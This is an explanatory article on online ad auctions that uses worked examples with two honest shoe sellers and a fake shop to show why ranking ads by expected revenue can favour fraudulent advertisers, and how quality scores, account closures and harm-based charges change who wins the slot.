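# How revenue-optimizing ad systems come to favour fraudulent advertisers

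## How does an online auction decide which ad a person sees?

Search engines and social networks earn most of their money from advertising, and they sell most of it by automated auction. When a person opens a page or types a search, the platform compares the ads that could fill the space, picks one and calculates what its advertiser owes, all before the page finishes loading. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both work this way. Some advertisers are fraudsters who pay to reach people they intend to cheat. Because of how the auction works, a system that ranks ads by expected revenue can come to favour these advertisers over honest sellers, even if nobody designed it to.

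### From page load to winner

The platform sells impressions, each of which is one showing of one ad to one person. Suppose a woman searches for running shoes and the results page has room for a single ad. The platform first gathers candidates. According to Google's help page *Auction*, the system finds every ad whose keywords match the search, then drops the ineligible ones, such as ads that target another country or that Google has disapproved for violating its policies. On Instagram, where nobody types a search, the candidates are the ads whose advertisers chose an audience that includes the person.

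Each remaining advertiser has a bid, the most it will pay for a click or some other result. Bids alone are a poor guide to revenue, because an advertiser who pays by the click owes nothing for an ad that people ignore. So the platform also estimates a predicted response rate: the chance that this particular person will click, or will go on to convert. A conversion is whatever action the advertiser wants after the click, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Multiplying the bid by the predicted response rate gives the core of the auction score, the number by which the platform ranks the ads:

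auction score = bid per click × predicted click rate × 1,000

The factor of 1,000 only makes the figures easier to read, since it turns fractions of a cent into dollars per 1,000 impressions.

For example, two honest shoe sellers might each bid what a click is worth to them. Seller A earns $20 per sale after paying for the shoes but before paying for ads, and 2% of the people who click its ad buy, so it bids $0.40 per click. Seller B makes a sale from the same percentage of clicks but earns only $15 per sale, so it bids $0.30.

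| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per sale | $20 | $15 |
| Share of clicks that end in a sale | 2% | 2% |
| Value of one click | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Share of viewers who click | 2% | 2% |
| Auction score, per 1,000 impressions | $8 | $6 |

A wins, but a lower bid could have beaten it. If 3% of viewers clicked on B's ad, B's score would be $9 and B would win the slot despite bidding ten cents less per click than A.

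The platforms' actual formulas have more parts. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors in the score: the bid, the quality of the ad and the page it leads to, certain minimum thresholds, the competitiveness of the auction, the context of the search (the person's location, device and search terms, among other things) and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number or additional links. Google computes the score once to decide whether an ad can appear and again to decide its position. Instagram shows the person the ad with the highest "total value score", which has three major ingredients: the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and an ad quality score. Both companies thus combine a bid and a predicted response with a quality score, the platform's own rating of the ad. Google includes the prediction in this rating, as the expected click rate, along with the ad's relevance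 and the page it leads to. Instagram counts the prediction separately, as the estimated action rate, and rates quality from sources that include viewers' feedback and flaws such as too much text in the image.

Multiplying the bid by the prediction gives an estimate of what the platform can earn from 1,000 impressions, according to Search Engine Journal's trade-press explainer *Unlocking The Secrets Of Google Ad Auctions*. The explainer adds that a publisher with a limited number of visits makes the most money by selling to whoever scores highest on that measure. This is nearly right, but ranking ads by expected revenue does not always maximize revenue. Li, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *An Adaptive Online Ad Auction Scoring Algorithm for Revenue Maximization*, constructed a case in which four soft-drink brands compete for three slots. With quality scores that predicted clicks accurately,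 the search engine earned $5.50 an hour. Giving Coke and Pepsi equal scores swapped their positions and raised the total to $5.90, although no brand had changed its bid. A third set of scores, which no longer matched the actual click rates, brought in about $6.53. The numbers are invented and so are not evidence of what any real platform does, but the example shows that a platform can use quality scores to raise revenue as well as to measure ads.

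### What the winner pays

A wins with a score of $8 but pays $6 per 1,000 impressions, because the winner of a second-price auction pays only what it needs to beat the runner-up, and B's score is $6. Those impressions bring A about 20 clicks, so A pays about $0.30 a click, less than its bid of $0.40. The 20 clicks earn A $8 on average, so it keeps $2 after paying for the ads.

This rule is attractive because, with one slot, an advertiser can do no better than bid its true value. A's bid affects only whether A wins, since B's score sets the price A pays. If A lowered its bid to $0.35, it would still win and still pay $6. If A bid $0.25, its score would fall to $5, and it would lose the auction and the $2 it would have gained by winning. B would not benefit from bidding above its true value either. A bid of $0.45 would give B a score of $9 and win it the slot, but B would pay $8 for clicks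 worth $6.

Most search pages have room for several ads, and the rule applies to each slot in turn. Li and colleagues, following the economist Hal Varian, describe the auction in four steps. First, advertisers choose their bids. Second, the search engine ranks the advertisers by bid times predicted click rate. Third, each advertiser pays the minimum that keeps its position. Fourth, if there are fewer bidders than slots, the last bidder pays a reserve price, which is the lowest price at which the platform will sell a slot. If B had stayed away and the platform had set a reserve of $3 per 1,000 impressions, A would have paid $3. With a reserve of $7, B could not have taken part and A would have paid $7. With a reserve of $9, the slot would have stayed empty.

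Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives a fuller example, in which five advertisers have scores of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5. An ad needs a score of at least 40 to appear above the search results and at least 8 to appear below them. The first advertiser pays just enough to beat the second's score of 50. The second pays just enough to meet the minimum of 40, because no other advertiser below it qualifies for the top of the page. Below the results, the third pays just enough to beat the fourth's score of 10, and the fourth pays just enough to meet the minimum of 8. The fifth advertiser's ad does not appear. Google's *Ad Rank thresholds* explains that the system sets these minimums in each auction, and that they vary with the topic of the search, the position on the page, the user's location and device, and the quality of the ad. Lower-quality ads face higher minimums.

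When a page has several ad slots, an advertiser can gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it. If the shoe page had a second slot that attracted half as many clicks, with a reserve price of $0.05 a click and only A and B competing, A would still keep $2 per 1,000 impressions in the top slot. In the lower slot it would get 10 clicks worth $4, pay $0.50 for them and keep $3.50. A would therefore do better by bidding less than B. Advertisers in such auctions have reason to bid below their true value and to keep adjusting their bids as their rivals change theirs.

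Real auctions also depart from the pure second-price rule. Google states that two ads with similar scores have similar chances of winning the position, and that as the gap widens, the leading ad becomes more likely to win but may pay more for the added certainty. Other auctions are first-price, so the winner pays its own bid. According to *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024), these are widespread in display advertising, the trade in banners and similar ads on websites. Under that rule, A would not bid its full $0.40. It would try to bid slightly more than B, and if it guessed B's bid well, it would again win at a little over $6. The rule changes how advertisers bid and who keeps the gains, but in this example it does not change who gets the slot.

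### Paying for clicks, paying for sales, and letting the platform bid

An advertiser can pay by the impression, by the click or by the conversion, and the choice determines who bears the risk of a poor response. An advertiser who pays by the impression loses money when people ignore the ad. If the advertiser pays by the click, the platform bears that risk, but the advertiser still bears the risk that people who click will not buy. Payment by conversion moves both risks to the platform. Google has offered advertisers the option to pay only for conversions on its network of outside websites and apps, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*.

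To compare such different offers, the platform has to convert them to one unit. Seller A could offer $8 per 1,000 impressions, $0.40 per click or $20 per sale. If 2% of people who see the ad click on it and 2% of those who click buy, all three offers get the same score of $8, provided that the platform predicts these rates correctly. An advertiser can also bid for one event and pay for another. Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, gives settings for an advertiser who wants to spend $10 per app install while Meta bills by the impression. Meta combines the advertiser's bid, its bidding strategy and the probability of the desired result into what it calls an effective bid.

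Most advertisers now use automated bidding, in which the advertiser states a goal and the platform sets the bids. The goal may be to get as many sales as possible within a fixed budget, at a given average cost per sale, or at a given return on each dollar of advertising. Google reported in *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, a guide with figures from 2021, that more than 80% of its advertisers were using automated bidding. For each auction, the software predicts how likely a click is to convert, using signals such as the time of day, the device, the browser, the person's city and whether that person has visited the seller's site before. It then calculates a bid from the prediction and the advertiser's goal.

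In the simplest case, the software bids the advertiser's target cost per sale times the predicted conversion rate. If A sets a target of $20 a sale, the software bids $0.40 for an ordinary shopper, who has a 2% chance of buying after a click. It bids $0.80 for someone with a 4% chance, which raises A's score to $16. For someone with a 1% chance it bids $0.20, so A's score falls to $4 and B wins instead. A sets only the $20 target and never sees the separate bids.

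The working versions bid a little more aggressively than that. Aggarwal and colleagues model an automated bidder as a program that multiplies the advertiser's value for each impression by a constant, chosen to collect as much value as possible while keeping the average cost within the target. The winner of a second-price auction usually pays less than it bid, which leaves room to bid higher. In the example, A pays $0.30 a click, or $15 a sale, well under its $20 target, so the program could raise A's bids and win more auctions until the average reached $20. According to Google's guide, its algorithms may likewise increase bids to capture more conversions when a campaign has been running below its target cost. A earns exactly $20 a sale, so this would leave it no profit, and a sensible A would name a lower target.

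With automated bidding, the platform runs the auction and also bids on behalf of most advertisers in it, using its own predictions of what each viewer will do. The advertiser supplies the goal and a record of which clicks led to the result it wanted.

### Who counts as a fraudulent advertiser

A fraudulent advertiser is someone who buys ads to cheat the people who respond to them. Fake shops take payment for goods and send a worthless imitation, or nothing. Investment scams lead people to a sham trading site, where they deposit money and see growing but invented profits that they cannot withdraw. Impersonators pose as a bank, a government office or a celebrity to obtain passwords or payments. Sellers of bogus remedies promise weight loss or a cure that their product cannot deliver.

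DeBlasio, Guha and colleagues found several of these in the internal records of Bing, Microsoft's search engine (*Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud*, 2017). They list diet and body-building supplements, anti-ageing creams, counterfeit goods, pages that imitate a login screen to steal bank credentials, and fake anti-virus software for people the advertiser has convinced that their computer is infected. They counted as fraudulent any advertiser whose account Bing had shut down under its own policies. This includes some who cheated Bing itself by paying with stolen cards, but misses any that Bing never caught. The researchers also acknowledge that some cases are hard to classify, such as ads that imply an endorsement without stating one.

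Click fraud differs from fraudulent advertising in that its victims are the advertisers. The fraudster typically poses as the owner of a website that carries ads and generates fake clicks on them, often with a network of hijacked computers, to collect a share of what the advertisers pay. This fills the platform's response data with clicks that no customer made. A fraudulent advertiser, by contrast, wants real people to click its ads, so its click rate is genuine. Its conversion rate is genuine too, since a completed payment at a fake shop is as much a conversion as one at an honest shop. When the platform predicts that a person is likely to respond to such an ad, it may well be correct.

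Platforms can act against these advertisers by disapproving an ad before it reaches the auction, and Instagram says it may make adjustments that affect auction outcomes and prices. The ranking can also reflect some signs of a bad experience. Instagram's quality score draws on feedback from people who hide an ad and on signs of sensationalized language. In Search Engine Journal's account, Google's thresholds represent the predicted cost of showing an ad that would put users off clicking on ads in future. But these signals measure how people react to ads and how the ads look, and a buyer may discover a loss only weeks after the click.

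Suppose that A's shoes fall apart within a month and that A refuses every refund. A still earns $20 a sale, 2% of viewers click and 2% of those buy, so its score is still $8 and it beats B, whose shoes last for years. The formula includes what a response is worth to the advertiser (the bid) and how likely the person is to respond (the predicted response rate), but not what happens to the buyer.

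## Why can a fraudster outbid an honest seller?

The most an advertiser can pay for a click without losing money depends on how often a click leads to a sale and on how much a sale earns:

highest affordable price per click = conversion rate × profit per conversion

This formula gives seller A's bid of $0.40 a click when profit is counted before advertising costs. It applies to any business that makes money from clicks, including a fraudulent shoe shop that has no shoes to sell.

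### A fraudster joins the auction

Suppose A charges $60 for a pair of shoes and spends $40 on buying, packing and shipping them, which leaves $20. A fraudster, F, sets up a fake shop, advertises the same shoes at the same price and ships nothing. Refunds take back 20% of the money, so F keeps an average of $48 per payment. Only 1.25% of F's clicks end in a payment, because some shoppers find the site suspicious and leave, but a click is still worth $0.60 to F. If 2% of viewers click on F's ad and the platform rates the quality of all three ads equally, F's auction score is $12.

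| | Seller A | Seller B | Fraudster F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept per sale, before ad costs | $20 | $15 | $48 |
| Share of clicks that end in a payment | 2% | 2% | 1.25% |
| Value of one click | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Share of viewers who click | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Auction score, per 1,000 impressions | $8 | $6 | $12 |

F wins and pays $8 per 1,000 impressions, just enough to beat A. Without F, A would have won and paid $6, so the platform earns $2 more than it would have from honest sellers alone.

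F finds one victim in every 4,000 impressions. After refunds, victims lose an average of $12 per 1,000 impressions, of which F pays $8 to the platform and keeps $4. The platform and F both gain from the sale of the ad slot, but the victims are not party to that sale, so economists call their loss an externality.

F can raise the platform's revenue even when it loses the auction. If F's score were $7, it would come second, and A would pay $7 for the slot instead of $6.

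### What raises and lowers the fraudster's bid

F's main advantage is that it has no goods to pay for. That matters most where honest sellers work on thin margins, as A does. An honest company selling a $60 program that costs almost nothing to supply might keep $55 a sale. If it converted 2% of its clicks into sales, it could pay $1.10 a click and easily outbid F. With no goods to pay for, F can also advertise any price it likes, whereas A loses money on every pair it sells for less than $40. DeBlasio and colleagues reproduce a Bing ad offering 75% off "C0ACH" handbags, with a zero in place of the letter O, a common trick for getting past filters that block brand names.

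F also has no reputation to protect. A could make $48 a sale too, by taking the money and shipping nothing, but it would lose its future customers. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) cites earlier fieldwork suggesting that companies rarely rely on the courts to make each other keep promises. They keep their promises mainly because breaking them would lose them future business. F expects no future business under its current name, so this threat does not affect its bid.

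Some fraudsters use stolen cards, so clicks cost them nothing and the break-even formula sets no upper limit on their bids. DeBlasio and colleagues therefore expected fraudsters on Bing to bid more than honest advertisers, but most did not. The exceptions were the biggest spenders, who regularly paid tens of dollars a click. Many of them sold products costing more than $100. The formula gives the most that a fraudster can afford to bid, but one who wants to avoid attention may bid much less.

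Other costs lower F's bid. Refunds already take $12 of each $60 payment. The platform may also close F's account, forcing F to buy or build another. DeBlasio and colleagues describe verified accounts as cheap and easy to buy on underground markets, but Bing blacklisted the payment cards, web domains and phone numbers of advertisers it caught, so F could have to replace those too.

Suppose that a replacement account, with a new identity, website and card, costs F $160, and that the platform closes each account after ten payments on average. Replacement then costs F $16 a payment, so F nets $32 instead of $48. That lowers the value of a click to $0.40 and F's score to $8, the same as A's. Ten payments take about 800 clicks, or 40,000 impressions. If the platform usually catches F sooner than that, the $160 is spread over fewer payments and A wins.

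This calculation assumes that each victim brings the account's closure nearer, for instance by complaining. If the platform instead closed every account after a fixed time, F would gain nothing by bidding less than the full $0.60, because it would already have spent the $160. The cost of a new account would then affect only whether F opened one.

An honest seller beats F when

honest click rate × honest conversion rate × profit per sale

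is greater than

F's click rate × F's conversion rate × (payment after refunds − account cost per payment).

The table below shows how far each of F's numbers would have to move, with the others unchanged, before F only tied with A.

| | In the example | At a tie with A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments refunded | 20% | 47% |
| Share of clicks that end in a payment | 1.25% | 0.83% |
| Share of viewers who click | 2% | 1.33% |
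| Account cost per payment | $0 | $16 |

A could also win the slot if more than 3% of viewers clicked on its ad. At exactly 3%, it would tie with F.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of how bad goods displace good ones. Its main example is used cars. An owner knows whether a car is a lemon, meaning a bad one, but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of a market to attract its worst participants when buyers cannot see quality.

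Akerlof shows with a model that the whole market can vanish. Suppose that cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. At any lower price, the average car on offer is still worth only three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold, although every sale would have benefited both sides.

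Akerlof applied the model to fraud and concluded that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". Dishonesty therefore prevents honest trade as well as taking money from victims. In the shoe example, A loses the $2 it would have kept per 1,000 impressions, and its would-be customers don't get the shoes.

In Akerlof's market, lemons push the price down until the owners of good cars withdraw, whereas an ad auction drives out honest sellers because F pushes the price of the slot up. A loses even if shoppers trust every ad they see, and it doesn't gain if they become equally suspicious of all ads. If distrust halved everyone's conversion rate, A's score would fall to $4 and F's to $6, so F would still win. The platform's revenue would fall from $8 to $4, which gives it a long-run reason to care about trust.

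That reason is weaker than it looks, because advertisers and platforms share the public's trust in advertising. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge a group of sellers by its average quality, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group rather than to the seller who provided it. An honest ad makes people a little more willing to respond to the next one, which may be F's. Similarly, a platform that removes fraudsters raises confidence in online ads generally, including those on rival platforms.

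Buyers who learn slowly may stay in a market full of fraud that the buyers in Akerlof's model would abandon. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the seals that websites display to show they are trustworthy with automated safety tests by SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. Informed users would have ignored such a seal, and sites would have stopped paying for it, but Edelman argues that it could survive if enough users were naive or if users still judged it by the reputable companies that had carried it earlier. TRUSTe also earned its fees from the sites it certified, so stricter standards would have reduced its revenue in the short run. An ad platform is in a similar position, since the advertisers it would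 have to reject are paying customers.

Akerlof also lists institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences, and each has a counterpart in advertising. A right to a refund is a kind of guarantee and directly lowers F's bid. A brand name lets a cheated customer retaliate by not buying from that brand again, but F can change its name or use someone else's. The closest equivalent to a licence is advertiser verification, which checks who an advertiser is before its ads may run.

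### Can heavy advertising be a sign of quality?

Economists have also argued the opposite, that the advertisers who spend most are likely to be the best. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) distinguishes search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, such as the style of a dress, from experience qualities, which a buyer discovers only afterwards, such as the taste of tinned tuna. A false claim about a search quality gains a seller little, because the customer sees the truth in the shop. If a claim about an experience quality is false, the buyer's main recourse is not to buy again.

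This power gives good products an advantage in advertising. In a simplified form of Nelson's profit formula, where a customer buys at most twice,

profit = margin × first-time sales × (1 + chance of a repeat purchase) − advertising cost.

If good and bad products earn the same margin, the seller of the good one earns more from each new customer, because more of its customers return, and so can afford to spend more on finding them. Nelson concludes that heavily advertised brands tend to be better buys, and that even people who respond to advertising for foolish reasons end up choosing sensibly.

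Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalized the idea in 1986. In their model, a company launches a product whose quality buyers cannot see, and only customers who liked it buy it again. The company can spend heavily on advertising that contains no information. If it spends more than a bad product could earn back from customers who mostly do not return, only a good product is worth advertising that heavily, so a rational buyer can treat the expense as evidence of quality. A high introductory price can be part of the same signal.

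Repeat purchases could let A win the shoe auction. If half its customers bought a second pair without A paying for another click, a new customer would be worth $30 instead of $20. A could then pay $0.60 a click and match F's score of $12. If more than half bought a second pair, A would win.

The argument fails for F because it assumes that good and bad products have similar margins, so that repeat purchases determine which seller can afford more advertising. F has no repeat customers, but it makes $48 on the first sale. As long as fewer than half of A's customers return, F can afford any advertising bill that A can, and the buyer can't infer from a large bill which of them is honest. Edelman gives the general condition for such signals, which also applies to heavy ad spending: a seal raises the chance that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy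 ones.

Online auctions weaken the signal in other ways. Buyers have to notice the expense, as they do when a brand appears on every billboard, but someone who sees one targeted ad has little idea how much the advertiser spends in total. Advertisers also risk less when they pay only for clicks than when they buy space in a newspaper or on television, as Animesh, Ramachandran and Viswanathan (2005) observe in *Quality Uncertainty And Adverse Selection In Sponsored Search Markets*. They also found that in early search auctions, lower-quality sellers bid more than higher-quality ones for goods whose quality is hard to judge before buying, although they measured a seller's quality by its web traffic.

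Nelson did consider deception, and argued that advertisers have most reason to lie where consumers are least inclined to believe them. He reasoned that families had been trying advertised brands for generations and would have noticed if they were bad buys. This is reasonable for products people buy repeatedly, such as tinned tuna, but it does not apply to fake shops, because a victim who learns to avoid F's shop won't recognise the one that F opens next week under another name.

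Nelson also argues that a law against false labels, if only moderately well enforced, makes a false label more profitable for anyone who escapes detection, because the law gives people a reason to believe labels in general. Likewise, if users assume that a platform has screened the ads it shows, a fraudster who gets past the screening gains from their confidence.

### Cheating the platform and cheating its users

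The Bing records mix two kinds of fraudulent advertiser with opposite effects on the platform's revenue. Someone who buys ads with a stolen card commits payment fraud. When the card's owner disputes the charge, the bank reverses it (a chargeback), and the platform isn't paid for the ads it showed. Someone who pays for their ads but cheats the people who respond to them commits consumer fraud, and the platform keeps the advertiser's payment.

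The shoe auction shows the difference if F pays with a stolen card in one case and its own money in the other.

| Per 1,000 impressions | A wins, no fraud | F wins and pays its bill | F wins with a stolen card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform receives | $6 | $8 | $0 |
| Change for the platform | | +$2 | −$6 |
| Victims lose, after refunds | $0 | $12 | $12 |

Shoppers lose the same amount in both cases, but the platform would lose $2 by removing the F that pays and save $6 by removing the F that doesn't. A platform that cared only about revenue would therefore work hard to stop stolen cards but have much less reason to stop fake shops.

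The platform would still have some reason to remove F. F brings in an extra $2 per 1,000 impressions and cheats one person per 4,000 impressions, so the platform gains $8 for each victim. If victims then used the platform less or clicked on fewer ads, and this cost the platform an average of more than $8 per victim in later revenue, removing F would pay. The victim's own loss, $48 on average after refunds, is not part of this calculation unless a court, a regulator or public anger makes the platform bear some of it.

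Payment fraud is also easier to detect than fraud against buyers. The platform learns from a chargeback how much money it lost and which account failed to pay. A buyer whose shoes never arrive may complain to the shop or a bank, or not complain at all, and the platform may never connect the loss to an ad. DeBlasio and colleagues describe payment fraud as often detectable through chargebacks. They also report that the most prolific fraudulent advertisers on Bing paid very large bills over long periods, which makes it unlikely that they were using stolen cards.

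In practice the two kinds of fraud overlap. Once Bing had caught an advertiser cheating users, it could blacklist the advertiser's cards, and an advertiser without many other genuine cards then had to use stolen ones to continue. Payment checks can therefore catch some advertisers who cheat users, but they are least effective against those who can keep paying with genuine cards. Those are the advertisers whose removal costs the platform revenue. Microsoft sometimes accepted that loss, as when it banned ads for third-party technical support, then the largest category of fraudulent spending on Bing.

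## Do quality scores keep deceptive ads out?

So far, every ad in the shoe auction has had the same quality rating. Real platforms give different ads different ratings, and a good rating is supposed to mean a good experience for the user. Google's *About ad quality* describes the rating as an estimate of the experience people have when they see a search ad and when they reach the page it links to. But the first quality score measured only clicks, and predicted clicks are still a large part of the rating.

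### From the highest bid to the highest expected revenue

Overture, then named GoTo, began selling search ads by the click in 1997. It put the highest bidder at the top of the page and charged each advertiser its own bid. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes how this led advertisers to use software robots to keep their bids a cent above the next bidder's. In February 2002, Google introduced a second-price rule and began weighting each bid by the ad's click rate. Overture, which Yahoo later bought, copied the pricing rule but still ranked ads by bid alone in 2006.

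Ranking ads by bid alone wastes space on ads that few viewers want. Suppose a casino bids $1 a click to appear on searches for running shoes, and 0.2% of viewers click. Under Overture's ranking, the casino beats seller A, who bids $0.40. With second-price payment, the casino pays $0.40 a click, so its two clicks per 1,000 impressions earn the search engine $0.80. If the search engine instead multiplies bids by click rates, the casino scores $2 per 1,000 impressions. Seller A wins with a score of $8 and pays $6 per 1,000 impressions.

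Google (2002) gave a different reason in its announcement, saying the new method "ensures that users see the most relevant ads first". The two reasons support the same ranking as long as people click the ads that are useful to them.

*Implementing Sponsored Search in Web Search Engines*, by Feng, Bhargava and Pennock, simulates a search engine whose advertisers each have a willingness to pay per click and a relevance score. The relevance score represents both how useful the link is and how often people click on it. The search engine attracts more users when the average relevance of its ads is higher. Ranking by bid times relevance did at least as well as the three alternatives in every case they tried. Ranking by bid alone came close when the most relevant advertisers also tended to pay the most, and closer still when an editorial filter removed irrelevant ads first. They list the "less-than-perfect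 correspondence between relevance and clickthrough rate" among the things their model leaves out, and deceptive advertising is an extreme case of that mismatch.

Edelman and colleagues note that Google's quality score was at first simply the estimated click rate. Google later added the landing page (the page that opens after a click) and the ad's relevance, which Google's *Using Quality Score to improve your performance* defines as how closely the ad matches the searcher's intent. Advertisers can look up a rating from 1 to 10 based on these components, but Google's *Quality Score* explains that this rating is a summary and that the auction uses its own estimates instead.

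### A discount for a false claim

When the ranking multiplies bids by click rates, an ad with more clicks needs a lower bid to hold the same position. If the platform predicts clicks correctly, the winner pays

price per click = runner-up's auction score ÷ (1,000 × winner's click rate).

Google tells advertisers that higher-quality ads typically cost less per click. This is a sensible reward for an honest seller. If the seller rewrites a vague ad so that more shoppers see the seller has what they want, the seller, the shoppers and the platform can all gain.

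F can earn the same discount by lying in its ad. Suppose F adds "official outlet, 70% off" and the share of viewers who click rises from 2% to 3%. Suppose also that the extra visitors are as likely to pay as the others, and that A is still the runner-up with a score of $8.

| Per 1,000 impressions | F's original ad | F's ad with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 30 |
| Auction score | $12 | $18 |
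| Price per click | $0.40 | $0.27 |
| Platform receives | $8 | $8 |
| Victims lose, after refunds | $12 | $18 |
| F keeps | $4 | $10 |

The platform still earns $2 more than it would without F. F keeps the whole gain from the lie, because A's score sets the price. If a second fraudster with an equally effective lie joined the auction, its score of $18 would set the price instead, and the platform would collect everything the winner took from its victims.

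If a second-price auction had ranked ads by bid alone, F would still have won, but it would have paid A's bid of $0.40 for each of its 30 clicks. That comes to $12, which is $4 more than F pays when bids are weighted by clicks.

The example assumes that the extra visitors pay. If the false claim attracted only people who left without paying, F would still make the same number of sales from 1,000 impressions. Each click would then be worth $0.40 to F instead of $0.60, and if F lowered its bid to match, its score would return to $12. A lie helps F in the auction only if it brings in more payments per impression.

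The other components of the quality score could in principle undo F's advantage. To give A the slot, they would have to cut F's score by more than half, from $18 to below $8. A smaller cut would leave F in the slot but make it pay more, as Meta's penalty bids do.

### Signals beyond the click

Most of the signals that platforms add concern the ad and the page it leads to, and F can satisfy these by copying an honest shop. F easily matches the searcher's intention by claiming to sell exactly the shoes the person is looking for. Google's *Landing page* lists the usefulness of the information on the page, ease of navigation, the number of links and the expectations that the ad created. It adds that highly rated pages are usually well organised and contain text related to the search. A good copy of A's website has all of this. F can also show the platform's checkers a different page from the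 one shoppers see, which is called cloaking.

Some rules target misleading ads more directly. Google has trained its systems to predict when a search ad leads to an unexpected page with no way onward, and it shows fewer such ads. Google gives the example of a person who wants a login page and lands on a promotion. Meta prohibits overly sensationalized headlines, and landing pages with little original content and a majority of unrelated or low-quality ads. These rules work against clickbait sites, which earn money by showing visitors more ads. F seems not to fit this pattern, because a person who clicks on its ad expects a shoe shop and finds what looks like one.

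Visitors' behaviour after the click is more informative. According to Jon Loomer (2025), a trade writer on Meta advertising, Meta treats it as a bad sign when people click and leave at once. This puts F at some risk, because part of its audience finds the site suspicious. But most visitors to any shop leave without buying, including 98% of A's and 98.75% of F's. Google does not use advertisers' reported sales to assess ad quality, so F's lower conversion rate does not count against it there.

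People can also hide or report an ad. Jon Loomer's *Low-Quality Ad Content and Post-Click Experiences* lists three options for hiding: a single ad, everything from that advertiser, or an ad that has appeared too often. Loomer points out that people also hide and report harmless ads, since some dislike all advertising. These reactions arrive quickly, but they mostly measure irritation, and a shopper who believes the 70% discount has no reason to be irritated. Someone who realises weeks later that the shoes aren't coming may want to report the ad, but has to remember it and find it again first.

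A survey sent after the purchase comes closest to measuring the harm, because buyers report on the goods themselves, but their answers come late. Suppose that F buys 100,000 impressions a day and that the platform waits three weeks before surveying buyers, to allow for slow deliveries. With the false claim in its ad, F takes about 37 payments a day, so it has nearly 800 victims before the first survey goes out, and it may have closed the shop by then. Surveys are better suited to catching a business that sends poor goods but keeps the same name.

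### Do deceptive ads draw more clicks?

F gains from its false claim only if more people respond, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Li and colleagues give two plausible examples but measured neither effect. They suggest that an ad reading "The Lowest Prices Guaranteed!" would attract more clicks than one reading "Save on Tennis Racquets", and F can use the first line without having to honour it. They also expect a shop with a good reputation to attract more clicks than one that keeps disappointing its customers, which would favour A.

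The closest measurement comes from Yahoo's mobile news feed. *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions* (Stourm and Bax, 2017) reports a study by Zhou and colleagues in which the quarter of ads with the highest click rates contained the largest proportion of highly offensive ones. Clicks can therefore be a poor guide to what people want to see, but this doesn't show that lies attract clicks, because an offensive ad can be truthful. For example, a disgusting picture of a toenail may advertise an ointment that works. The same data linked users' annoyance to how reliable they thought an ad's information was, so people do object to some ads they distrust, but they wouldn't object for that reason to an ad that successfully deceived them.

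In *Certified Boost Design for Quality-Aware Auto-Bidding*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2025) compared the commercial value of ads with a user-experience score on a large advertising platform. They divided the data into five segments by revenue per user and found no positive correlation between the two. A platform can't assume that its most profitable ads are the ones its users like best. But five averages are too few to establish that worse ads earn more, and the experience score does not measure fraud.

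There is also evidence that a poor experience reduces clicks over time. Stourm and Bax report that Google cut the number of ads on mobile search pages by more than half in 2013, and that users' click rates rose by up to 4% within ten weeks. But if bad ads make people click less on ads in general, A loses clicks along with F, and their relative ranking may not change.

F beats A with any click rate above 1.33%, so it doesn't need a higher rate than A. Someone impersonating a bank may do best with an exact copy of the bank's own ad. The case against relying on clicks therefore doesn't depend on deceptive ads attracting more of them. Even if they attract somewhat fewer, a high bid can make up the difference.

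### Charging advertisers for the harm

Instead of looking for better signs of quality, a platform could put a price on harm and subtract it from the bid. Abrams and Schwarz (2007), in *Ad Auction Design and User Experience*, proposed an auction of this kind. Bax (2019), in *Collecting Charges for Ad Impact on User Experience for Different Price Types*, writes the score in a form that covers harm from seeing an ad as well as from clicking on it. Per 1,000 impressions, it is

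modified score = 1,000 × [(bid per click − user cost per click) × click rate − user cost per impression].

The winner pays enough to beat the next-highest modified score, plus the charge for its own ad. Bax notes that a search ad affects users mainly when they click on it, whereas a display ad can annoy people who only see it.

F would lose the shoe auction if the user cost included everything that victims lose. Of the people who click F's ad, 1.25% lose $48 each, which averages $0.60 per click. F bids $0.60, so its modified score would be zero, and A would win and pay $6. The result would be the same with other numbers, because all of F's income comes from its victims' losses, and a charge equal to those losses cancels out the most F could afford to bid. A more convincing lie would not help F, because it would raise the charge by as much as it raised F's revenue.

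Abrams and Schwarz proved that their auction has an equilibrium, a set of bids that no advertiser would want to change, in which total welfare is as high as possible. Welfare is the value of the ads to advertisers minus their cost to users. They assumed that advertisers maximize their own profit and that the platform knows the user cost of every ad.

### Who gains from the charge

Even a correct charge might drive advertisers to a rival platform. Stourm and Bax studied auctions with a single slot to find when the charge would not drive advertisers away. They compare the charge to a Pigovian tax, which makes polluters pay for the damage they do to others.

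In one example, ten advertisers compete. The highest bidder offers $6.04, but its annoying ad would cost the platform $2.20 in future revenue. Another advertiser offers only $4.50, but its more pleasant ad would bring in an extra $0.09. An ordinary second-price auction picks the highest bidder and leaves the platform with $3.37 after the later loss. If the auction charges for annoyance, the $4.50 bidder wins and the platform ends up with $3.84. The winner's profit is also higher, at $0.75 instead of $0.47, because its lead over the runner-up is larger once the auction counts annoyance.

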